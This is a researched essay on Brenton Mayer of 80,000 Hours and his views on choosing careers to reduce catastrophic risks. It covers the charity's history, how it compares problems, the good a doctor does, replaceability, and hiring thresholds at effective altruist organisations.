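# Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours on choosing a career to reduce catastrophic risks

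## Who Brenton Mayer is and where his views are recorded

Brenton Mayer is a former medical doctor who works at 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people who want to do as much good as they can with their careers. He joined in 2017 as a career coach, led the charity for a little over a year as interim chief executive, and is now its Director of Special Projects. Much of its advice concerns catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a global scale, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI systems that people cannot control. People who take these risks seriously have to decide which ones to work on, what kind of work to look for, and whether taking a particular job would change anything. Mayer has commented on all of these questions, though seldom at length and nearly always from inside the organisation, so his opinions are easier to understand with some background on 80,000 Hours.

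### How 80,000 Hours began

80,000 Hours came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Effective altruists typically make comparisons such as how many years of healthy life two health charities each provide per pound. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, traced its origin to such a comparison in an oral history he recorded with his colleague Rob Wiblin in June 2022. As a student at Oxford, Todd heard the philosopher Toby Ord explain that Britain's health service will spend about £20,000 to give a patient one more year of healthy life. Ord said that other programmes do ten times as much good for the same money, some do a hundred times as much, and the very best might do a thousand times as much. About a week later, Todd signed the pledge of Ord's group, Giving What We Can, to give away a tenth of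 his income.

Todd then reasoned that if charities differ a thousandfold, careers presumably do too, because anyone can at least choose to work for the better charity. That inference needs a further premise about how much an extra employee adds, because Ord's figures compare what money buys. One more employee at an excellent charity may add a great deal or almost nothing, depending on who would otherwise have had the job.

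Will MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, was planning a talk on the same question. The two wrote it together and gave it in February 2011. Todd remembers an audience of 20 to 25, of whom perhaps six changed careers completely. This is a founder's recollection from eleven years later, and nobody knows what the six would have done without the talk. One listener, Richard Batty, urged MacAskill to start an organisation. Batty, MacAskill and at least two others set up High Impact Careers that summer, and Todd took charge of it as autumn approached.

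The founders of 80,000 Hours had found very little research to guide them. Wiblin told Ariel Conn (2017), in *Choosing a Career to Tackle the World's Biggest Problems*, that they began with questions such as how likely a person is to become a Member of Parliament, or how many lives a doctor saves. Within a couple of months they were learning things that no one else had written up.

Todd hated the name High Impact Careers. A helper called Tom suggested 70,000 Hours, after the opening line of a philosophy paper by MacAskill, but a professor of poetry whom Todd consulted preferred the rhythm of 80,000. MacAskill changed the paper to match. Working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years comes to 80,000 hours, although Todd conceded that the true figure depends on the country and the age of retirement. Wiblin told Conn that the number is large enough to justify a good deal of planning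 at the start of a career, but too small for anyone to work on all of the world's problems. According to the blurb of EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count*, a more recent interview with Todd, how to spend those hours may be the most important decision for a person who wants to change the world.

In his paper and his half of the 2011 talk, MacAskill argued for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income, as a trader might do by funding the salaries of five charity workers. Todd's half covered research, government and advocacy, and by his own account no one remembered it. Press coverage then strengthened the association between 80,000 Hours and earning to give. In November 2011 the founders offered journalists the story that bankers could do more good than doctors or charity workers if they gave the money away, and MacAskill went on the BBC's *Today*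 programme, which has a couple of million listeners. Readers who know 80,000 Hours only from that campaign will have a mistaken idea of what it recommends now.

### What the charity offers

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, eight or ten people worked in a back room behind an estate agent's office. Its *Meet the team* page now lists about sixty. Writers and editors maintain the website, which includes a career guide, reviews of particular careers and profiles of global problems. Wiblin and other hosts make a podcast, which began in 2017 as a series of one- to three-hour interviews with specialists. Advisers speak to individuals one to one. Other staff run a job board, find candidates for employers or make videos, and engineers are building an AI career adviser.

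The main menu of the 80,000 Hours website has a separate entry for AI careers, next to the career guide. The site's list of core problems starts with power-seeking AI systems. It also includes extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and great power conflict, with factory farming, global health and climate change further down.

The job board is the service that users can most easily misread, because they may take a trusted adviser's list of vacancies for a list of the best jobs. Mayer has discussed this on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where the page *All of brentonmayer's Comments + Replies* collects his contributions. He says the board leaves out jobs that employers never advertise, many openings at very young organisations and roles that people design for themselves, and that it gives graduate study too little prominence.

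### Terms that the advice relies on

An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. A pandemic that killed everyone would be existential, while one that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe from which the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that no later generation could overthrow would also be existential, which is one reason the charity can list extreme concentration of power alongside engineered pandemics. The distinction matters for careers because people who give great weight to future generations will often prefer working to reduce a small chance of permanent ruin over working to prevent a much more likely disaster from which the world would recover.

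Career capital is anything that puts a person in a better position to do good later. Wiblin's list for Conn included skills, contacts and credentials. He also included savings, because people who live from one pay cheque to the next cannot easily leave a job that does no good. A graduate who spends two years learning to program and saves six months' salary has built career capital, even if the job itself helped nobody.

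Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. A surgeon who saves a patient whom the surgeon on the next shift would have saved anyway has done good work but had no counterfactual impact on that patient. Todd recalls Ord teaching him, before 80,000 Hours existed, about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. Replaceability is hard to judge because an applicant rarely knows who else applied or what the runner-up would have done instead. Mayer's most distinctive writing, on how organisations hire, deals with this difficulty.

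### Mayer's working life

Mayer trained and worked as a doctor. In his 2017 interview with Conn, he named Australia as the country where he worked. By then he had co-founded two nonprofits, Effective Altruism Australia and Run to Better Days, which according to 80,000 Hours promote effective development aid for people in extreme poverty. By contrast, 80,000 Hours was already giving most of its attention to the long-term future when he joined it that year.

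He started as a career coach and later moved to what the charity calls internal systems. That work included impact evaluation, an attempt to measure whether and how much the charity's advice changes people's careers. Writing as brentonmayer, he told one questioner that he had been responsible for this "until late last year", which fits a handover at the end of 2022, when his job changed abruptly.

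In May 2022, 80,000 Hours (2022) announced that Todd, who had led it for ten years, would become President and that Howie Lempel would succeed him as chief executive. Six months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed. This caused legal and financial trouble for Effective Ventures, the pair of charities (one British, one American) that housed several projects, including 80,000 Hours, which was not then a separate legal entity. Effective Ventures' *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* explains that Lempel took leave in November to run the British charity through the crisis, and that Mayer, until then Director of Internal Systems, became interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours in December.

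Mayer took over when the project's parent charities had just begun to coordinate its legal, financial and communications strategy much more closely, and he was standing in for Lempel, who might come back. Lempel wrote in *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK*, in the autumn of 2023, that he was leaving for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and that Mayer had been doing "a great job" and would carry on for the time being. The search for a permanent successor considered three internal candidates and dozens from outside. In January 2024, Wiblin (2024) reported Bowerman's appointment in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* and thanked Mayer, who welcomed the choice and expected to become chief operations officer under Bowerman. 80,000 Hours also planned to leave Effective Ventures and form its own legal entity. Its staff page now lists its own board of directors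 and gives Mayer's title as Director of Special Projects.

Mayer's months in charge matter to his later opinions mainly because he has since written that 80,000 Hours should have made AI its main focus in 2023, and that the failure to do so was his own mistake.

### Where to find his views

The public record of Mayer's views consists mainly of one interview, many forum comments and some recent writing about management. None of these is a statement of how he thinks a person should choose a career. The 80,000 Hours career guide does not provide one either, because its main author was Todd.

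The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published Conn's interview with Mayer and Wiblin as a podcast on 29 September 2017. The version that Conn published in the *Huffington Post* is an edited selection from the same conversation. Wiblin answered the questions on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, so the interview's advice on entering AI safety is his. Mayer spoke about coaching, medicine, the worst cases of climate change and the careers that 80,000 Hours discourages. He tends to say "we" and "our take", so even his own answers are better evidence of what the charity recommended in 2017 than of his personal views. Some of that advice will have become outdated in the nine years since, as AI has become far more capable.

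The forum comments cover a longer period and show more of Mayer's own judgement, but nearly all of them answer a particular person. In one, posting as brentonmayer, he tells a critic that career advice "can't be universally applied" and that an effective career takes a lot of independent thought. In another, he tells an impatient reader that the charity rarely publishes its reviews because they take so much staff time, and that covering 2021 and 2022 in one report saved hundreds of hours. Such remarks are good evidence on the point at issue but weak evidence on anything broader, because he was correcting one person's emphasis and might have corrected the opposite error just as firmly in someone else. He is also not a neutral witness when he answers criticism of 80,000 Hours, because he works there, as he often mentions.

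One long reply about hiring needs more careful reading than the rest because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote and signed it. Mayer talked his thoughts through with Claude on his way to work, then re-read the reply and adjusted it slightly. He has said elsewhere that even small redrafts by Claude can bring in suggestions he does not mean to endorse. The facts and opinions in the reply are presumably his, but its exact wording is not strong evidence of what he thinks.

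His fullest reasoning is in the writing on management. *Slot hiring vs bar hiring* is from Same Page, a blog its author writes with Max Dalton, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The author is almost certainly Mayer, whose comments refer readers to his Substack for his model of hiring and use some of the post's unusual terms, such as recruiting by "talent profiles". The post is for managers deciding how many people to employ, so job-seekers have to work out how it applies to them. The author doesn't claim the central distinction as his own. He thinks it had been circulating among effective altruists for at least eight years, and he says his view of it changes somewhat each time he looks at it.

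## Choosing a problem and a career path

When Conn asked what happened when somebody came to 80,000 Hours for coaching, Mayer said he first found out which causes interested the person, their background and what they could become good at. Then he tried to work out what was keeping them from a career that would do a great deal of good. He finished by suggesting resources, introducing them to people in the relevant field and giving them a few practical steps. His account is in the Future of Life Institute's *80,000 Hours with Rob Wiblin and Brenton Mayer*, the full recording of the 2017 interview.

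Working out a person's obstacle takes the most judgement. Sometimes the person needed to pick a different problem, and sometimes Mayer knew of a vacancy that would suit them. Others had overlooked something small. His example was that people should try several kinds of work early in their careers, before postgraduate study rather than after.

### Exploring early, and advice at 20, 40 and 60

Mayer gave no reason for that order, but another answer in the interview, probably Wiblin's, mostly explains it. People are very bad at predicting what they will enjoy and where their strengths lie, so they have to find out by doing things. A doctorate takes years and prepares a student for a fairly narrow range of work. A graduate who spends a year in a government department and finds they dislike policy has lost much less than one who finds this out near the end of a policy PhD.

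The advice in the same answer changes with age. A 20-year-old has 30 or 40 years to use a new skill, so exploration and career capital come first. A 60-year-old has little time to benefit from retraining and should look for a job where existing skills and contacts can do a lot of good immediately. A 40-year-old can still apply a general skill, such as writing or public speaking, to a new problem, but should also be starting to help people directly. Age matters here mostly because it affects how many working years are left, which is why shorter AI timelines have since changed the advice for young people.

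### How 80,000 Hours compares problems

Mayer told Conn that 80,000 Hours judges a problem by its scale (how large it is), its neglectedness (how few people and how little money are already devoted to it) and its solvability (how much progress more effort would bring). Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the best opportunities.

Wiblin's history of the charity's priorities illustrates the method. Its researchers first noticed that money goes further in poor countries, where health problems that rich countries have largely solved still kill people. Wiblin guessed that a person could do 10 or 100 times as much good by focusing there. The researchers then considered factory-farmed animals, which suffer in enormous numbers and have few charities working for them. Finally, they concluded that only a small fraction of everyone they could help is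 alive today. By 2017 Wiblin thought that people could do the most good by working on the long-term future, including existential risks.

Each step moved towards a group with less money and attention, but the last also made success much harder to observe. Wiblin admitted that if someone works to prevent nuclear war and no war breaks out the next year, that is "basically no signal at all" that the work helped. A reader who doubts that anybody can reliably influence the distant future could accept only the first two steps.

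### Climate change and its worst cases

Of the four risks Conn raised (AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change), Mayer thought climate change did worst in the standard case, probably because it was the least neglected. The world was spending about $300 billion a year on it. Spending has almost certainly risen since 2017, which would strengthen his point.

He made an exception for extreme warming, which he thought accounted for most of the expected damage. He cited the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman for a 10% chance of more than 4.8°C of warming and a 3% chance of more than 6°C. Those odds apply if carbon dioxide reaches about 560 parts per million, twice its pre-industrial level, and Mayer thought there was a decent chance it would. The highlights Conn published omit the condition, so her readers could easily have mistaken the odds for unconditional forecasts.

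The odds Mayer quoted now look too high. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, judged in its sixth assessment that climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) is very likely between 2°C and 5°C. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between values below and above that range, the chance of exceeding 5°C is about 5%, half of what Mayer quoted for a slightly lower threshold. In *Good news on climate change*, two writers who disagree about the absolute risk agree that it is lower than Wagner and Weitzman's work suggested.

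Wagner has conceded less, writing in HeraldNet's *Carbon's impact on temperature worse than we thought* that the assumptions in *Climate Shock*, his book with Weitzman, were conservative enough to match a newer and narrower range fairly well. The more recent *Probable Climates* (Kim, Behrndt and colleagues, including Wagner, 2026) gives 66% ranges for warming by 2100, which describe the central cases and leave out the extremes that concerned Mayer. His percentages should probably come down, but a few per cent is still a large chance of a disaster on that scale.

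Extreme warming is also less neglected than Mayer's division implies, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that ordinary climate spending keeps out of the air reduces the chance of six degrees of warming as well as three. More specialised work was neglected, and Mayer sensibly suggested better forecasting, research on feedback loops that could speed up warming, and international cooperation. He also wanted early research on geoengineering, such as spreading calcium carbonate dust in the stratosphere to block some sunlight, so that governments would understand the dangers before they were desperate enough to try it. Wiblin was warier, because geoengineering is so cheap that a single medium-sized country could go ahead recklessly, and he wasn't sure that developing it would reduce the overall risk. He preferred work on solar power and energy storage.

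### Whether to become a doctor

Conn pointed out to Mayer, whose own profession was medicine, that the world needs doctors. Mayer agreed, but said the question was where the next talented and altruistic person should go. He estimated that a doctor in a rich country adds a total of about five to ten years of healthy life across all their patients for each year of work. Most professions cannot match that, but he thought a doctor could do several times more good by giving 10% of their income to the charities with the best evidence.

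His estimate now looks generous. Gregory Lewis, in *How much good does a doctor do?*, had arrived at 3 to 15 years of healthy life for each year a British doctor works, a range that comfortably contains Mayer's. Lewis, who has since left clinical practice to work on biological risks, cut the figure in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, an update from 2023. He began by comparing countries, fitting a curve to the years of healthy life that 100,000 people lose annually and the number of doctors they have:

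years lost = 500,000 / (8.96 + doctors) + 25,060

The article's footnote gives 50,000 instead of 500,000, but only 500,000 reproduces the article's results. With 300 doctors, roughly the British level, the curve gives 26,678 years lost. One more doctor reduces that to 26,673, a gain of five years.

But countries with more doctors also tend to be richer, and wealth improves health in other ways. When Lewis controlled for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality, the gain fell to about 2.5 years and was no longer statistically significant. He then proposed halving it at least once because nurses and other staff contribute to it, and again because a rejected applicant would take the same place at medical school. Two halvings would leave about 0.6 years, but Lewis settled on roughly one year of healthy life per year of work, or one or two lives saved over a career.

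The case for donating is stronger. In his first year as a junior doctor, Lewis gave away about £10,000, half of it to global health charities. At around $5,000 per life saved, that half saved about 1.6 lives, while his clinical work saved perhaps 0.1, even before the last two corrections.

Mayer also suggested working where doctors are scarce. He said Rwanda had roughly six doctors per 100,000 people, while Australia, where he had worked, had about 270. Gashugi et al. (2025) put Rwanda's figure for 2019 at nearly 12, still far below Australia's. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)*, Lewis estimated that one more doctor adds 2.5 years of healthy life annually in Britain, 14 in India, 62 in Kenya and 141 in Burundi, which has only 10 doctors per 100,000 people. He warned that the other three estimates are even less certain than the British one, and that very poor countries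 may need sanitation and community health workers more than doctors.

On the same model, a doctor's whole career in Burundi does about as much good as giving $940,000 to charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. That is roughly $25,000 a year, or an eighth of an average American doctor's salary. An American doctor who stayed in the US and followed Mayer's suggestion to give away 10% would do nearly as much good as one working in Burundi.

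Mayer would rather have a talented, altruistic person work to reduce existential risk than practise medicine, and he wanted the world to publish more papers on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles. He gave no figure for how much good such work does. His preference depends on how much future generations matter and how likely one person is to affect them, and better data on doctors cannot settle either question.

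He didn't apply the preference to everyone. Some of his fellow students could only imagine being doctors, and he thought medicine was plausibly the best choice for them. If somebody can only see themselves being happy in one job, he said, they should probably do it. He would encourage them to use the qualification well by working in a poor country, donating, or moving into public health, where he expected each doctor to do significantly more good.

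### Careers to avoid

Mayer was blunter about jobs that help nobody. He also thought some careers were worse than a close alternative. For someone who plans to earn to give, he thought management consulting was almost always better than investment banking, because the pay was similar and consultants learn skills they can use elsewhere. He had the same objection to corporate law, which also takes a long time to enter. He gave no salaries, and the argument fails for anyone who would earn far more as a banker. Wiblin knew people with exceptional mathematical ability and a passion for finance who could give away millions of dollars a year.

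Mayer also read out part of the charity's list of harmful jobs, which included factory farming, homeopathy, patent trolling and fundraising for charities that achieve nothing.

### Routes into AI work in 2017 and 2026

Wiblin, who answered Conn's questions on AI, described four routes. People with technical ability could learn machine learning and use it to make AI systems do what humans want. Those who understood politics, law or economics could work on policy, such as how to stop rival governments or companies from neglecting safety in a race. Others could support this work through communications, operations, fundraising or design. 80,000 Hours had searched unsuccessfully for a web designer for about six months, until the previous one came back. The last route was earning to give, which Wiblin ranked low for AI because rich donors were already interested and struggled to find people with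 the right technical skills.

In May 2026, when his rewritten career book came out, Benjamin Todd kept all four routes in his advice but changed the emphasis. Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that he still considers losing control of AI the most important and neglected risk. He now puts much more weight on non-technical work, partly because he expects AI to transform all of society and partly because employers say they are short of managers, communicators and policy staff. He thinks people can move into such jobs within a few months. He advises them to do some introductory reading and a course, decide which kind of work suits them, ask organisations how they could help, apply widely and complete a project to show employers. Mayer's coaching had similarly ended with introductions and a few next steps.

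Donating has also become a higher priority. Todd includes it among the best things people can do without changing jobs. His example is METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which has about 30 promising projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. This supports giving only if METR can use the money to hire good staff. The host of The Cognitive Revolution concluded, in the introduction to *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview with Todd that month, that ambitious projects already had plenty of funding. A prospective donor can't tell from the general funding situation whether a particular organisation needs money, and should ask it what it would do with more.

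The larger change is in how far ahead people should plan. Todd plans around three possibilities: AI automates its own research within one to four years, very powerful systems arrive during the 2030s, or progress stalls for longer. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people should ask when they could do the most good, which may not be when AI overtakes humans. He suggests planning over at least five or ten years. On that view, a 20-year-old in 2026 has a planning period closer to the one 80,000 Hours gave a 60-year-old in 2017, so exploration and career capital matter less.

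They still matter. Todd gives the example of a year of training that makes a person 20% more productive, which he says makes up for the lost time in four or five years. The trainee gives up a year's work and then gains a fifth of a year's work every year, so they break even five years after the training ends. For someone with only five years in total, a 20% improvement doesn't quite make up for the year spent training. Todd's case therefore depends on his claim that many people can improve by much more, for example by retraining in machine learning.

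He is also less worried about automation than many students are. He argues that when AI takes over part of a job, wages and employment in that job often rise at first. American radiologists still earn around $500,000 a year because analysing images takes only about a third of their time. He advises a student who could become a consultant to look for office work that relies on social skills and judgement in messy situations, rather than retrain as a plumber.

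### Work outside effective altruist organisations

Todd's evidence on staff shortages comes from surveys of organisations that 80,000 Hours already thinks are impactful. They are reasonable organisations to ask, but relying on them raises an older criticism that the charity steers people towards employers inside its own movement because those are the ones it knows. *Keeping everyone motivated*, a Forum post that Mayer answered in August 2019, argued that effective altruism had a convincing story only for the few who got jobs at its leading organisations, and that everyone else might associate the movement with rejection and drift away. The post proposed that more people stay in their own fields and bring effective altruist ideas to them.

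Mayer agreed and said he might go further. Replying as brentonmayer, he wrote that "the overwhelming majority" of high-impact roles were with governments, foundations, international agencies, large companies and universities, and that most people interested in effective altruism should take jobs there. He conceded that 80,000 Hours tended to highlight vacancies it knew about through the movement, though he thought the job board's AI policy section had largely corrected for this. He also noted that people with science doctorates could become scientific advisers in government, which few of them would consider.

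Mayer's main claim, that most good jobs are outside effective altruist organisations, is almost certainly true, because those organisations employ very few people. But it would be true even if their jobs were the best on average, so he concedes less than he seems to. An applicant needs to know how a realistic job in a ministry compares with a small chance of one at a leading effective altruist charity, and counting the good jobs in each place doesn't answer that.

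*The career and the community* (2019) argues that most effective altruists should spend their first few working years building career capital, but that the movement's social life pushes new graduates towards jobs at its own organisations instead. The post describes many of its claims as unsubstantiated. If the argument is right, a reassuring comment from Mayer would help little, because graduates would still notice which jobs their friends admired.

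When a reader complained that 80,000 Hours' priority career paths were out of reach for nearly everyone, Mayer replied that the paths were broader than they looked. Someone building career capital for AI policy was already on one, as was a congressional staffer, although the job board then listed no such jobs. He accepted that a concrete list of top options attracts people more strongly than general advice about how to plan, and said 80,000 Hours had no great answer to this. The job board's guide, which he quoted to another critic, warns users that their best option may well be a role the board doesn't list.

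The job board has since become more specialised, in line with the charity's 2025 turn towards AI. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours says it now lists jobs chosen for people who expect AI to transform the world in the coming years, including some jobs that mainly build career capital. He says job-seekers who are undecided about that forecast will find more variety on other boards.

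## Judging whether a particular job would add anything

Someone who has chosen a problem and a kind of work still has to judge whether a particular job would let them add anything. In its early years, 80,000 Hours judged this using the replaceability argument, which takes the good a person would do in a job and subtracts the good somebody else would have done in it.

In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, published by 80,000 Hours in July 2015, Todd backed away from how his charity had used this argument. He still thought the argument was sound, but people were drawing two bad conclusions from it. Some decided that they could ignore the harm a job does, and others that they would achieve little at an excellent charity, because someone else would do the same work in their place. The argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it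 appears, not how much smaller, so the remaining benefit or harm can still be large.

Todd thought the reduction could easily be modest. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is the top candidate, and may be much better than the next one. And whoever would otherwise have had the job can do good somewhere else.

Todd's 2012 master's thesis treated the size of the effect as highly uncertain, but 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that people's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Todd apologised because he feared this had put people off working for high-impact organisations, including his own. He now recommended either researching the particular job, for instance by asking the employer what they would do without you, or relying on factors that matter anyway, such as career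 capital and personal fit. Mayer's comments on hiring are useful mainly to people who want to do the research.

### Whether anyone else would do the work

A reader objected on the Forum that Mayer's argument about hiring would apply to every job. Mayer replied that it wouldn't, and sketched a rough procedure. The applicant first asks whether the employer would otherwise hire somebody else. Many employers would, because they have a post to fill and will give it to the best applicant. Others practise bar hiring, meaning they hire only people who meet a set standard and leave the post empty if nobody does.

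If the employer would otherwise hire someone else, Mayer considers how much good that person would do in another job and how much better one candidate would be than the other. Small differences in skill can matter a lot. In an example from the Forum post *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a donor gives $1 million after talking to one fundraiser but would have given nothing after talking to a slightly less skilled one.

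If the post would otherwise stay empty, what a new hire adds depends on the kind of work. A writer or podcast host adds articles or episodes that nobody else would have made. Mayer says 80,000 Hours would have hired 50 more people like those behind its video channel, AI in Context, if it could have found them.

A generalist who runs the payroll, among other things, is in a different position. If the charity didn't hire this person, staff would still need their wages, so a colleague would take over the payroll and drop something less urgent. Someone else might pick that up and drop something less urgent still. In the end, the least important task in the organisation would go undone. The generalist should therefore count the value of that task, not the value of everybody getting paid.

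This reasoning assumes that colleagues can take over each other's work without doing it much worse. In a charity of five people, the only person free to run the payroll may be a researcher who is bad at it, so the charity would lose good research and have a badly run payroll. A commenter on the post about coworkers made the related point that support staff can have a large impact by freeing other people's time. The post's author replied that this counts only if nobody else would have done the job equally well, so the applicant still has to answer Mayer's first question.

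Mayer accepts that ordinary replacement reasoning works for most stable sectors of the economy. In medicine, for example, Lewis lowered the estimated value of a British doctor partly because a rejected applicant would have taken the same place at medical school. To find out whether this reasoning applies to a particular job, Mayer suggests asking the organisation and then perhaps checking with people you trust whether its answer is reasonable. The second step is worth taking because an employer who wants a candidate to accept has a reason to say that nobody else is suitable.

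Even an honest employer may struggle to say what the runner-up would have done in the job, because jobs change. Mayer thinks of an organisation as a mass of work that managers divide into areas of responsibility and then group into roles that suit their staff. In 2024 the financial controller at 80,000 Hours began handing the accounts to an associate. The controller went on to lead the charity's departure from Effective Ventures and set up a legal function, and has since hired a new controller. An applicant who compared two candidates only on how well they would keep the accounts would have missed most of what the controller added.

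### A worked example

The reasoning is easier to follow with numbers. This illustration is not Mayer's, and the figures are invented. Ana has a job offer, and Ben is the person the employer would hire if it hired anyone else. The gain from Ana taking the job is

V − A − p(R − D)

where V is the good Ana would do in the job, A is the good she would do in her best alternative, and p is the chance that Ben gets the job if she declines. R is the good Ben would do in the job, and D is the good he would do elsewhere. By accepting, Ana gives up A. She also has a probability p of keeping Ben out of the job, which loses R but gains D.

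Suppose V = 10, A = 4, R = 8 and D = 5. If the employer would certainly hire Ben, the gain is 10 − 4 − (8 − 5) = 3. If the chance of that is only 20%, the gain rises to 5.4. If Ana assumed that Ben would certainly get the job if she didn't, but forgot that he would do good elsewhere if she took it, she would calculate 10 − 4 − 8 = −2 and turn down a job she should take.

When p is 1, the formula compares how much more good each person would do in this job than in another one. The difference is 6 for Ana and 3 for Ben, so Ana should get the job. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* recommends the same subtraction to employers, who would otherwise choose the applicant who would do the most good in the job. Its author expects this to change very few hiring decisions.

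Ana will find D the hardest number to estimate. Ben may take a job from a third person, who takes one from a fourth, and some of them may work on problems she thinks are unimportant. If she values Ben's other work at 2 instead of 5, her gain falls from 3 to zero if he would certainly have been hired in her place, and from 5.4 to 4.8 if there was only a 20% chance of that. *Replaceability with differing priorities* follows the chain of displaced candidates and similarly concludes that people whose priorities differ from other applicants' should favour jobs that would otherwise stay empty, because most of the benefit then comes from their own work rather than from what displaced candidates do next.

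Ana should calculate A in the same way. If her alternative is another charity job, she would displace somebody there too.

### Hundreds of applicants for one post

If good candidates are plentiful, p is close to 1 and R is close to V, so most people who get these jobs add little. Many applicants think this is the case. Siobhan Ball (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, described applying for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism since January of that year. Each attracted hundreds of candidates, and one attracted more than 1,200. She concluded that the supply of talent far exceeded demand.

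*80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a Forum post from early 2026, asked why organisations with plenty of money don't create more jobs if the problems they work on are so urgent. During the pandemic, technology companies that needed staff hired people who weren't quite ready and trained them.

The number of applicants is weak evidence by itself. One commenter told Ball that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications would have been hopeless, many of them automated. Ball replied that plenty of good people remain without those, but the number of applications can't show whether she is right. An 80,000 Hours staff member reported between 91 and 137 applicants in each of five hiring rounds.

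Mayer has discussed the same objection elsewhere on the Forum. He thinks an organisation can be desperate for staff and still reject nearly everyone, because it is hard to find people who contribute more than they cost. He calls this combination "awfully unintuitive". He limits the claim to organisations like those effective altruists often build, which produce research or content or have not yet found a product that people clearly want.

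He explains this most fully in a long comment, which Claude drafted from his spoken thoughts and he then reread. He thinks almost anyone could do some useful work, but a hire can fail in many other ways. The person has to be satisfied with the responsibilities on offer and agree with their manager about what they can handle. They have to be productive in that particular workplace, which rules out a significant number of people who work poorly from home and won't move. They need good judgement, because they will join in team decisions that affect everyone else's work, and they mustn't be disruptive. If a candidate had an independent 90% chance of passing each of these five tests, the chance of passing all five would be only 59%.

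Each new person also takes up managers' time and needs support from the operations team, so a hire has to be worth more than the salary. Mayer thinks a role makes sense only if at least one person in the world could do it well and has no better option.

Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, made a similar point in reply to the 2026 post. Barnes said that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills and background a role requires, and that organisations find it very hard to absorb more people.

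The post's author reasonably replied that if organisations can't hire because they lack managers, funders should pay for managers, onboarding and training. Mayer partly agrees, saying that the problem is partly one of skill and that 80,000 Hours has become much better at onboarding. But he expects more from new ways of organising work, like those at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that once took on many researchers by relying on peer coaching and not imposing a single research direction. He thinks each researcher produced less value than they would have in a more focused organisation, but that the total output was large and many of them have since done excellent work elsewhere. This gives the critics some support, since it suggests that an organisation willing to accept less value per researcher can sometimes do more good by growing.

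Another commenter on the 2026 post blamed employers for overvaluing experience within effective altruism, so that people with a couple of years in the movement beat candidates with much more responsible jobs behind them outside it. Mayer says most of the people 80,000 Hours hires are new to the field. But when he has hired from similar organisations, he has often found both the hiring decision and the onboarding at least three times easier. So preferring insiders may be reasonable for each employer but still leave the movement short of experienced managers.

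Mayer also argues that an organisation could triple in size every year and come to dominate the field if it learned to hire at scale while still producing work that funders would pay for. This incentive is a reason to believe that hiring is hard, but it doesn't show that employers have set their standards correctly.

There is little evidence from other employers. A commenter on Ball's post cited a survey in which leaders put the gap between their first and second choices at a median of $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball dismissed it because only seven people had answered. Another commenter calculated that the gap was about a third of the position's value and thought even that was too high. Managers know how their first choice turned out but can only imagine how their second would have done, and a hiring process repeated five times might select three or four different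 people. If the survey were right, Ben's R would be about 6.7, and Ana's gain would be 4.3 even if Ben were certain to replace her.

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advertises jobs helping animals, published 3,000 vacancies between 2021 and 2024. Employers readvertised 18% of the roughly 380 high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5% of the rest. This suggests that high-impact jobs are harder to fill. But the charity counted a job as high-impact partly because it needed scarce skills, so some of the difference comes from the definition.

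Shortages are easier to establish in particular fields than across a whole movement. Some lawmakers and researchers want independent organisations to audit the leading AI companies, but Irwin reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) that too few people have the skills to staff such organisations. Someone with those skills can reasonably assume a low p, much lower than a capable communications generalist should assume when applying to a well-known charity.

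### How sure an employer should be before hiring

In bar hiring, a manager must decide how likely a candidate must be to work out. Mayer studied this for Todd when Todd was chief executive, and recommended a threshold of about 80%. If a hire at the threshold just breaks even, that figure implies a failed hire does four times as much harm as a successful one does good. A 60% threshold would imply only one and a half times as much.

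Of the people 80,000 Hours then hired, more than 80% worked out. Mayer would expect this, because the threshold is a minimum and most hires were well above it. The charity often became more confident about someone after investigating a little more. When it remained unsure, it told candidates plainly that they might have a hard time, and those candidates were less likely to accept.

Mayer has seen one organisation use a threshold of around 60%, and thought it went badly. He made the opposite mistake with his own team from 2019 to 2022, when he set the bar too high, and he counts this among his three most important errors. He declined to say how many hires had done more harm than good, but said the success rate was very high, which is also what a manager who rejected too many people would see.

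Employers rarely learn what would have happened to the people they turned away. Mayer says he has more information than one might expect, because he sees how some of them do elsewhere and can test existing staff by giving them harder responsibilities. This evidence is useful, but someone who succeeds at another organisation might still have failed at 80,000 Hours. Mayer asks readers to treat his opinion as a data point. It is based on one manager's experience, mostly at one charity, and he has been confident and wrong before, in an error that he admits lasted several years.

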